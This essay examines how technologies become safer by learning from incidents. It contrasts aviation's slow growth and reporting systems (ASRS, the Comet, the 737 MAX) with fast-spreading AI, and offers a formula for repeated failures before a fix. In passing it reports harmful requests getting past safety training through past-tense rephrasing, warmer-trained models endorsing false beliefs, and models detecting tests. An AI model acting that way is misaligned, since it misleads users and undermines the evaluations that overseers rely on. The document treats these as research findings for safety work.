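# Learning safety from incidents when AI spreads faster than feedback

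## What does it mean to learn safety from incidents?

Learning safety from incidents means making a technology safer by using it, noticing where it fails, finding out why, and changing the design or the rules so that the failure does not recur. Aviation and nuclear power are the usual models. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) wants the same for AI. He began work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, in 2018 because companies were repeating mistakes that nobody had recorded. He concedes that AI failures have very different causes. In one, a camera system mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, and in another, a chatbot allegedly played a part in a teenager's suicide. But he argues that without a shared record, "every product team starts from zero".

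People disagree about whether this can work for AI, largely because of time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. Developers also replace these systems often. A failure can therefore reach many people before anyone understands it, and by then a newer system may have replaced the one that failed.

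Others think that learning from use has worked well so far. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic analysis of how fast to develop a risky technology, calls the 2023 open letter for a pause in "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight. It argues that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and that building them has taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. That judgement, from June 2026, can only reflect harm that people had noticed by then.

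### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An *incident* is an event in which a system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not, through luck or because somebody stepped in. *Latent harm* is harm that appears long after the use that caused it, such as illness from a building material installed decades earlier. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, measured in flights for an airliner, patients for a drug, or runs for an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser). Exposure to AI can still grow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

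Others define "incident" differently. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions used for AI and found that they differ mainly on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm". This matters for learning because a near miss can reveal the same weakness as an accident without anyone getting hurt. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether one model flaw that appears in thousands of separate deployments should count as one incident or thousands.

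### The learning loop

Safety researchers describe learning as a series of steps. *Designing System Reforms* describes a cycle of reporting, analysis, decision-making, implementation and follow-up, and notes that a failure at any step affects the end result. Spelling out what happens before the report and after the decision gives a loop of six steps: failure, detection, report, analysis, fix, and spread of the fix.

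The example of a stepladder shows how each can go wrong. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* describes a fatal accident in Hong Kong involving a stepladder with rungs too narrow for secure footing and no rigid locks to keep it in place. Suppose a manufacturer sells a household ladder that also lacks these locks.

The *failure* happens when the ladder's legs slide apart under someone changing a light bulb. This may take a while to happen if the ladder slips only on polished floors and most early buyers have carpet.

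*Detection* requires someone to recognize that the ladder was at fault. The person who fell may well blame her own footing. AI providers have automated monitors, but these miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. When harm is spread thinly over many people, the provider may not notice it unless those people report it.

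The *report* has to reach someone who can act on it, and the woman who fell may tell only her neighbour. Even professionals with a reporting system lose faith in it. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 healthcare workers described shortcomings, and their most common complaint was that reports rarely lead to concrete change. Companies have another reason to stay silent because, as McGregor notes, a frank written account of a harm can become evidence in a lawsuit.

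*Analysis* can stop too soon. If the manufacturer files the complaint under "customer misused ladder", the ladder will still lack a lock. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guideline from a European safety association, lists stopping at direct causes as a symptom of a failure to learn. Rigid reporting deadlines can have a similar effect. According to *Closing investigations*, a study of the English health system, they can make closing an investigation a higher priority than learning from it. AI incidents are also technically difficult to analyze, because researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

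A *fix* may not work the first time. The new lock might spring open under a heavy user, and the manufacturer will find out only by checking on ladders it has already sold.

*Spread of the fix* is the easiest step to forget. Every new ladder now has a lock, but old ladders without one are still in garages. A provider that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once. This advantage disappears with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers cannot recall these models after release. Known remedies are also not always adopted, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* raises the concern that some kinds of AI incident will persist even though established technical practices would prevent them.

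The *feedback lag* is the time from a failure's first occurrence until a working fix is in place wherever people use the system. The *detection lag* is the part of that time before anyone able to act notices the failure. In an invented timeline for the ladder, a customer suspects the design after two months, and her complaint reaches the manufacturer a month later. Tests take three months, and producing a lock that holds takes another four. The last ladder of the old design is thrown away five years after that. The manufacturer has a fix after ten months, but the feedback lag is 70 months, and the detection lag is the first three of them. Every ladder of the old design sold during the first ten months adds to the number that the fix must reach.

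For AI there is a second clock to set beside this one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ for the typical interval between consequential changes in capability that reach deployment, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ for the time that people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The worrying case is

$$\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

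If a significant change arrives every four months and an adequate response takes ten, two more changes will have arrived before the response to the first is ready. Safeguards may still be adequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and a developer can hold back a release until further controls exist. Whether control is falling further behind depends on how large each change is and how much each response achieves.

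### Trial and error, and anticipation

*Trial and error* means putting a technology into use and correcting it after failures. *Anticipation* means trying to find and prevent failures before use, by testing or analysis. Most industries do some of both. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error as a general route to safety. AI companies rely on it in what they call iterative deployment, in which they release systems in steps and adjust them based on what they learn from use.

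*Technology Speed Limits* models a closely related choice between learning by doing and learning by waiting. Learning by doing is risky because nobody can take the technology back afterwards. Waiting delays benefits that people want now, but it lets a society still stop if it learns in the meantime that going further is too dangerous.

AI developers need to learn from incidents because they cannot reliably anticipate failures. People put general-purpose systems to so many uses that no set of tests can cover every way of failing, according to Bengio and colleagues. They cite harmful requests that got past a model's safety training when the user rephrased them in the past tense. They also cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice,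 yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence of safety. Some failures will therefore appear only in use, whether or not trial and error is a good policy.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

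Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today those effects are clear, but the car is hard to change because other technologies have grown up around it and would have to change as well. Collingridge called this process *entrenchment*.

Collingridge put his hopes in *corrigibility* rather than better forecasting, which he did not believe would solve the problem. By corrigibility he meant choosing options whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and correct at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the signs he looked for that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. In his account, competition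 can make matters worse when rivals race to perfect one path and stop exploring others.

Croy pointed out that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell in a technology's early days how much to spend on it. A car maker in 1908 could hardly have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because it had neither the foresight nor the instruments. Even people who plan to rely on correction need some ability to predict, because they must decide what to monitor. Croy thought that most technologies allow moderately good predictions. His advice was more modest than Collingridge's. He recommended keeping at least some easily corrected options among those under development.

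The historical record is also more encouraging than the starkest version of the dilemma suggests. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success, much of it late. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, which they could do because the ways pollution causes harm were largely familiar even when the products were new. Parson cautions that catching up late counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. He found risks harder to manage when the causal mechanism was newly identified, when the danger depended on how people and institutions would respond, or when the technology was a diffuse and weakly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI looks much more like these cases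 than like car pollution.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues (2026) call the AI version of this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems grow more capable quickly, they write, but "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge" and hard to judge when it does. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

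The evidence dilemma closely resembles Collingridge's, but it differs in two ways. Collingridge's early regulator mainly lacks knowledge, whereas in the evidence dilemma acting early can also do harm, because a bad rule can become as entrenched as a bad technology. Collingridge's late regulator also at least knows what the problem is. With AI, even evidence that arrives as expected may describe a system that its developer has already replaced, and regulators then also have to find out how far it applies to the new model.

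Evidence is scarcer for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media, while for risks from future capabilities it rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Developers also know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Disclosing more would reduce the delay this causes, without anyone having to wait for more incidents.

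### When trial and error can work

We have good reason to expect trial and error to make a technology safer when four conditions hold. Errors must be *survivable*, meaning that the people and institutions that need to learn from them are still there and the damage can be repaired. They must be *visible* to someone able to act, and latent harm becomes visible only late. They must be *traceable to a cause*, or the fix will be a guess. Companies also have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Finally, people must *correct them before use has grown much*, because otherwise the correction comes too late for most of the people the failure could hurt. The stepladder meets the first three conditions fairly well and the fourth poorly.

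Wide use of AI could make the second and third conditions harder to meet. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that AI may erode the means by which people and institutions detect, contest and correct error, for example by weakening human expertise or making it harder to trace where a decision came from. The paper is a perspective piece that argues for this risk but does not measure it. It proposes that safety reviews of any AI system assess whether the system improves or degrades the surrounding institution's capacity to correct errors.

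## How did aviation learn from its accidents, and how long did it take?

Commercial aviation meets the conditions for trial and error better than most technologies do, but it still took decades to become as safe as it is. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, compares passenger deaths with boardings. It found one death for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, one for every 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to Fortune (2025). The risk roughly halved every ten years, and MIT News reports that it has fallen by a factor of 39 since 1968–1977.

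Boardings are a sensible measure of exposure because most accidents happen on takeoff or landing, as Haunschild and Sullivan note in *Learning from Complexity* (2002), a study of American airlines. A long flight has only one takeoff and one landing, so counting miles would make long routes look safer than they are.

More recent figures come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, in IATA's *Safety Report* (2026):

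| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (millions) | 36.1 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Accidents | 42 | 54 | 51 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Fatal accidents | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Deaths on board | 72 | 244 | 394 |

Whether flying is still getting safer depends on the measure. Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026). But IATA also estimates fatality risk, which accounts for the share of people on board who die. This risk averaged 0.12 per million flights over both the last five years and the last ten, so by this measure the second half of the decade was about as dangerous as the first. Two large crashes account for much of the 2025 death toll, and with numbers this small, a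 trend in either direction can be hard to detect.

### Who does the learning

Before an airliner may carry passengers, a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design, a process called *type certification*. The manufacturer has to show, through analysis and ground and flight tests, that the design meets published safety rules. Every aircraft of that type must then match the approved design, so a design flaw in one is probably in all of them, and a fix that works on one should work on the rest.

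After a crash, a specialised agency looks for the causes. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the regulator, the FAA, and can therefore criticise it as well as the airline. NTSB investigators try to explain accidents and leave legal blame to the courts. Because the people who could best describe what happened are often dead, investigators rely heavily on flight recorders. These store cockpit sounds and data about the aircraft's movements and systems, and are strong enough to survive most crashes.

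The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can require them through an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect, modify or operate an aircraft in a particular way. Directives apply to aircraft that airlines already own, so safety improvements can reach older aircraft as well as new ones. Improvements that no regulator requires spread less reliably. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made them.

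### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their instructions in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but according to NASA (2021) there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines.

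The FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 to close this gap, and it has become a model for proposals to report AI incidents. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they believe endangered safety. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. This division matters because NASA, unlike the FAA, cannot suspend a pilot's licence. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the database.

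Reporting also gives pilots limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event to NASA in time. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a personal incentive to report honest mistakes.

NASA says the system has received more than two million reports, over 106,000 of them in 2023, and that no reporter's confidentiality has ever been breached. Analysts screen the reports for urgent hazards and can alert the FAA or another body able to act. By September 2017 they had issued over 6,350 alerts from some 1,485,000 reports, according to NASA (2017), or about one for every 230 reports. Other reports are useful only when analysts read many of them together. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told NBAA (2012), a business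 aviation association, that the "sterile cockpit" rule came out of ASRS reports. The rule forbids crews to chat or do unnecessary tasks during critical parts of a flight, such as takeoff and landing.

The number of reports is a poor guide to how dangerous flying is. ASRS received more than 60,000 reports a year around 2012 and over 106,000 in 2023. Reporting is voluntary, so the increase could reflect a greater willingness to report, more flights or more hazards.

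### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke apart in the air near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people on board died. The British airline BOAC, which operated it, grounded its Comets. Investigators had little wreckage to examine and thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers made changes to guard against fire and several other possible causes, and BOAC resumed flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke apart near Naples, killing 21 people.

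This time the aircraft stayed on the ground until investigators knew the cause. The Royal Navy raised wreckage from the seabed. Government engineers at Farnborough put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of a flight. The fuselage burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated stress makes small cracks grow. The cracks had started near the corners of openings in the cabin.

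The first fix to the Comet failed because its designers had guessed at the cause of the accidents. Only about twenty aircraft of the first model were built, so the mistake put relatively few passengers at risk. Investigators found the real cause within the year. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, the same year as the Boeing 707, which went on to carry far more people. The makers of later jets could therefore use the lesson before most passengers had flown in a jet.

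### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had the benefit of what the industry had learned since the Comet. The FAA certified it on 8 March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. It had heavier engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose if it detected that the aircraft was about to stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and pilots did not know about the software because their manuals left it out (The Jakarta Post, 2020).

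On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff and killed all 189 people on board.

The FAA identified the danger quickly. Eight days after the crash, it issued an emergency directive, having already decided that Boeing would have to change the design. In the meantime, the directive told crews to use existing procedures, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing document (2019). Passengers' safety therefore depended on pilots recognising the problem and reacting in time. Much of what is known about the FAA's response comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff that strongly criticises both Boeing and the FAA.

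On 3 December the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. The estimate assumed that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, the FAA's forecast of 15 crashes comes to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The MAX fleet accumulated only about 110 aircraft-years between the Lion Air crash and the next one, so the FAA's figures imply roughly a 1% chance of another crash in that period. This may help explain why waiting seemed acceptable. But if the estimate of how pilots would react was too optimistic, the true chance was much higher.

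Boeing had evidence that it was too optimistic about how quickly pilots would react. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, long enough to be catastrophic in flight. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that the company had told the FAA or its customers.

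On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that a software fix might take "maybe six weeks-ish". The fix was still not ready 15 weeks later, on 10 March 2019, when MCAS again acted on a false reading and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more aircraft since the Lion Air crash, bringing the fleet to 387. At that growth rate the fleet would have doubled in a little over six months, while the planned fix was due about nine months after the first crash.

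The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists the work that followed, including identifying seven safety issues and testing new software that used two flight control computers at once. The FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, about 25 months after the first crash.

FAA officials defended their decision not to ground the fleet after the Lion Air crash. Steve Dickson, who led the agency from August 2019, told Congress that it had not known the root cause at the time, and Indonesian investigators did not publish their final report until October 2019. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, argued that airliner design had always counted on pilots to intervene when something failed. But Dickson later confirmed in writing that the agency already knew how a bad sensor had made MCAS push the nose down. It did not need to know every contributing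 cause to see that the same thing could happen again. Grounding the fleet would have kept more people from being exposed to that risk while Boeing worked on the fix.

### What research shows about airline learning

Better technology and stricter regulation also make flying safer, so falling accident rates do not prove that airlines learn from accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan tried to separate these influences using 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They asked whether airlines learn more when their failures have many different causes or when the same cause keeps recurring.

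They sorted the causes in NTSB reports into 23 categories and measured how varied they were with the formula

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{23} P_i \ln P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of causes that fall into category $i$. An accident with a single cause scores 0. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error score 0.64, while a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error score 1.10, because the causes are spread over more categories. For each airline, the researchers combined the scores from the previous three years, giving recent events more weight. They compared the result with the airline's later rate of accidents and incidents, controlling for its size, age, profits and number of previous events, among other things.

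Airlines whose failures had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within individual events was associated with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average rate of 4.07. The same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. Airlines with more previous events also improved, but an increase of one standard deviation in the number of events was associated with only about 0.2 fewer.

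Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that varied causes make it harder to blame the pilot and stop investigating. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked further and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged both the pilot and the mechanics to rush.

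Airlines with varied failures later had fewer pilot errors. This correlation fits this explanation but does not establish it, because pilots may simply have learned more from a wider range of events. The benefit also appeared mainly at specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from the rest of the industry's experience.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether airlines also learn when luck prevents an accident. The study tracked changes within individual American airlines from 1990 to 2007, using a statistical method suited to counts of rare events. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger.

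People can learn from a near miss only if they recognise that they have had one. The Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018 had malfunctioned in the same way on its previous flight. That crew switched off the motor that was moving the stabiliser and landed safely, but their maintenance report left out important details, and the aircraft still had the fault when the next crew took over.

### Learning when accidents are rare

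As accidents become rarer, airlines have fewer to investigate and find it harder to tell whether a change has helped. The number of fatal accidents can easily rise from seven one year to eight the next by chance alone. The problem is worse for a single airline. An airline that makes a million flights a year would need about 17 years without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that its fatal accident rate is below one in 5.6 million flights, the recent world average. By then it would have replaced many of its aircraft and retrained its crews several times.

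Success can also make people complacent, according to decades of research cited by Madsen and colleagues. They put the risk of American commercial flying at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. An airline that has gone years without an accident may be well run or just lucky.

The industry has learned by studying events that are much more common than accidents. According to an article from LSE, most airline safety investigators work for airlines, reviewing reports of minor incidents, near misses and operational failures, and never examine wreckage. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes near accidents as an important source of information in industries where accidents are rare but disastrous.

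Airlines also study flights on which nothing went wrong. In flight data monitoring, analysts download the recordings of these flights and search them for departures from normal practice, such as a landing approach that was too fast or too steep. If many crews come in too fast at a particular airport, the airline can change the procedure before a plane runs off the runway. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit during an ordinary flight and notes hazards, mistakes and how the crew deals with them. Neither method depends on a pilot noticing a near miss and deciding to report it.

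One weakness of these methods is that analysts must decide in advance what to look for. Recordings of normal flights would have revealed little about how pilots react to an MCAS failure, because MCAS never activated on most flights. Accident investigations therefore remain important. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* notes that IATA has warned that delays in these investigations hold back safety improvements.

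### What made learning easier in aviation

Aviation now grows slowly. Flights increased by about 2% from 2024 to 2025, and at that rate exposure would take about 33 years to double. Traffic grew much faster in the early jet age, but manufacturers still had to build each aircraft and airlines had to train crews to fly it. The MAX fleet grew unusually fast, but it still took almost two years to reach 387 aircraft. By contrast, a company that puts an AI model on its own servers can offer it to millions of people on the first day.

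Airliner designs also last a long time. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX, half a century later, was a version of the same aircraft. Lessons from one decade therefore remain useful in the next. But the MAX's resemblance to older 737s made a new and dangerous piece of software easier to overlook. Daniel Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that Boeing had designed the MAX to feel familiar to 737 pilots so that airlines could save on training.

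Good records help investigators find causes and help researchers compare airlines. Airlines count their departures, so researchers can compare an increase in accidents with the increase in flying. Flight recorders preserve data from the last minutes before an accident, and even a badly damaged aircraft leaves physical evidence, as the Comet did.

Approval before sale lets regulators look for faults while no passengers are at risk and gives them the power to ground a type afterwards, but it does not guarantee safety. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had followed the rules. The committee's staff took this as proof that the rules were inadequate, since an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice in five months.

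Airlines also share an interest in public trust, because one airline's crash may make passengers afraid of flying in general, which can cost its competitors money. This gives airlines a reason to share safety information even while they compete on fares and routes. Haunschild and Sullivan cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's suggestion that the efficient spread of information about errors may help explain why airlines have so few serious accidents. Pilots have a more personal reason to report what goes wrong, because they are on board when it happens.

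## How many times will a failure recur before its lesson arrives?

How often a failure recurs before people fix it depends partly on the feedback lag and partly on how fast use of the technology grows. If use grows tenfold while engineers look for a fix, the failure will affect far more people than if use stays level. The *doubling time*, the time exposure takes to double, measures this growth. A short formula combines it with the feedback lag. The formula is arithmetic done for this comparison, not a published result.

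### The repeat formula

Suppose every run of an AI agent carries the same small chance of one particular failure, say one in a million. On average, the first incident comes after a million runs. Let $D$ be the doubling time of the total number of runs so far, and $L$ the feedback lag. During the lag the total grows by a factor of $2^{L/D}$. If the runs up to the first incident produced one failure, the larger total will have produced about $2^{L/D}$ failures by the time the fix is in place. All but the first are repeats:

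$$\text{expected repeats} = 2^{L/D} - 1$$

The result does not depend on the chance of failure per run. A rarer failure first occurs later, when more people are using the system, and the greater use cancels out the lower chance per run.

A lag of one doubling time gives one repeat, a lag of two gives three, and a lag of five gives 31. Because the number of repeats grows exponentially with the lag, halving the lag prevents more than half of them. With a doubling time of 75 days, cutting the lag from one year to six months reduces the number of repeats from about 28 to about four.

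These are averages, and luck matters a lot. The chance of no repeat is $2^{-L/D}$. After a lag of two doubling times, one failure in four will not have recurred, so a company that took that long to fix a fault may wrongly conclude that it acted fast enough.

The Boeing 737 MAX provides a rough check on the formula. The fleet was doubling in a little over six months and a fix was due nine months after the first crash, so the formula gives between one and two further crashes before the fix. For the 19 weeks before the second crash, it gives about 0.6 crashes, while the FAA's forecast implied only about a 1% chance of one. The formula is a crude starting point because it ignores everything the FAA knew about pilots and sensors. But a crash so early in the aircraft's service was evidence that the danger might be greater than the forecast assumed.

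### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the chance of failure per run stays constant, that exposure grows exponentially, and that the fix works completely. With a doubling time of six months and a lag of one year, it gives three repeats.

The chance of failure may fall if users learn to avoid a fault, or rise if attackers share a way to trigger it. If that chance also doubles every six months, the failure recurs 15 times in the year instead of three.

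Growth may slow. If use stayed level from the day of the first incident, there would be about 1.4 repeats during the year.

A sudden launch, by contrast, can make the formula's estimate far too low for common failures in popular products. The formula assumes that the fault was already there when few people used the system, but a company can add a faulty new model to a product that already has millions of users. If the failure happens about once a week at launch and use then grows at the same pace as before, it will recur more than 100 times during a one-year lag.

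A fix may also fail, as the first one did for the Comet, and then the lag continues. Or it may reach only some users, which is likely when people run their own copies of an open-weight model. If a fix reaches 90% of use and the remaining 10% grows at the old pace, incidents fall by 90% at first but return to their previous frequency within about 20 months.

Acting on near misses can greatly reduce the number of incidents before a fix. If near misses are ten times as common as incidents with the same cause, and people recognise the first near miss and start work on a fix, they can expect 0.4 incidents before the fix is ready. If they wait for the first incident instead, they can expect four, including that one.

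### How fast is exposure growing?

Airline flights double only about every 33 years, so the formula gives just 0.04 repeats even over the 25 months that the MAX took to return to service. This estimate fits hazards that have been present throughout aviation, such as ice on the wings. But a new aircraft type starts with no flights, so its exposure can double much faster than the industry's.

No public count of AI agent runs compares with the airlines' count of departures, so estimates have to rely on indirect measures such as revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) of about 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025 and over 65 billion by the end of July 2026. The later figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source. These figures imply that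 the run rate doubled about every 75 days.

Growth has since slowed. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* puts Anthropic's revenue at 4.8 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, 11.6 billion in the second and 16.8 billion in the third, so the doubling time lengthened from about 71 days to about 170. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that the run rate then rose from about 71 billion dollars on 30 September to 81 billion a month later, a pace similar to the third quarter's. Anyone who had extended the growth of early 2026 through the rest of the year would have greatly overestimated exposure.

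Revenue also depends on prices and what customers buy. Anthropic says its agent products need more computing power, so spending could rise faster than the number of tasks. Mint notes that the company has historically counted gross sales through cloud partners as revenue, although it does not receive the full amount. Customers who broke the terms of service brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

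User numbers have grown more slowly. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, collects OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT. Weekly users rose from 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September or October 2026, a doubling time of about 20 months. The doubling from 400 million to 800 million had taken eight months.

The recent growth was also uneven. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead, the company says its last 200 million users arrived in 60 days. At that pace, users would double in about seven and a half months. But according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI still described the total as "more than 1.2 billion" on 2 December. User growth also has a limit, because three more doublings would exceed the world's population.

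In a count of users, someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts the same as someone whose agent works all day. Mediasat describes OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026 that act without a prompt and browse websites on their own cloud computers. In December, OpenAI extended them to its $20 monthly plan. Exposure to agent failures can therefore rise steeply even if no new users join.

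Google publishes a figure closer to the amount of work its models do, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) they read and write. Google processed over 16 billion tokens a minute in the first quarter of 2026 and 22 billion in the second through the services that let other software call its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai unveils strong Q2 results*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reports that the number was nearly 32 billion by late October, more than four times that of a year earlier. This gives a doubling time of just under six months. Tokens are still an imperfect measure, because a model that writes longer answers uses more of them without doing more tasks.

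The table applies the formula to each measure, with a lag of 81 days, taken from the AI agent incidents of 2026, and a lag of one year:

| Measure of exposure | Doubling time | Repeats with an 81-day lag | Repeats with a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flights, 2024–2025 | 33 years | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT weekly users, October 2025 to autumn 2026 | 20 months | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Google tokens, year to October 2026 | 6 months | 0.4 | 3 |
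| Anthropic revenue, second to third quarter of 2026 | 170 days | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic run rate, January to July 2026 | 75 days | 1.1 | 28 |

All five measures describe current use, but the formula needs total use so far. The two double at the same pace only under steady exponential growth.

For agents, a doubling time of about six months seems the most reasonable guess, since Google's token count and Anthropic's recent revenue have both doubled at roughly that rate. The user count is a better guide to failures that depend on how many people talk to a chatbot. Some researchers argue that AI spreads through the economy more slowly than such counts suggest. If use doubles every six months, a company that fixes a failure within 81 days will often avoid a repeat, but one that takes a year should expect several.

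### Why safer use may not mean fewer incidents

The repeat formula covers one fault, but a complicated system has many. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), the British software engineers Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how unreliable a program can still be after a given period of use. They assume that the program starts with $N$ faults and that programmers remove each one the first time it causes a failure.

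Consider a fault that causes failures at a rate $\lambda$ per unit of exposure. The chance that it has caused no failure after exposure $T$, and so is still in the program, is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$$

A fault with a high failure rate has probably shown itself already, and programmers have removed it. A fault with a very low rate is probably still there but rarely matters. The worst case lies in between, at $\lambda = 1/T$, where the contribution is $1/(eT)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. Adding up the worst cases for all $N$ faults gives an upper bound on the expected failure rate:

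$$\text{failure rate} \le \frac{N}{eT}$$

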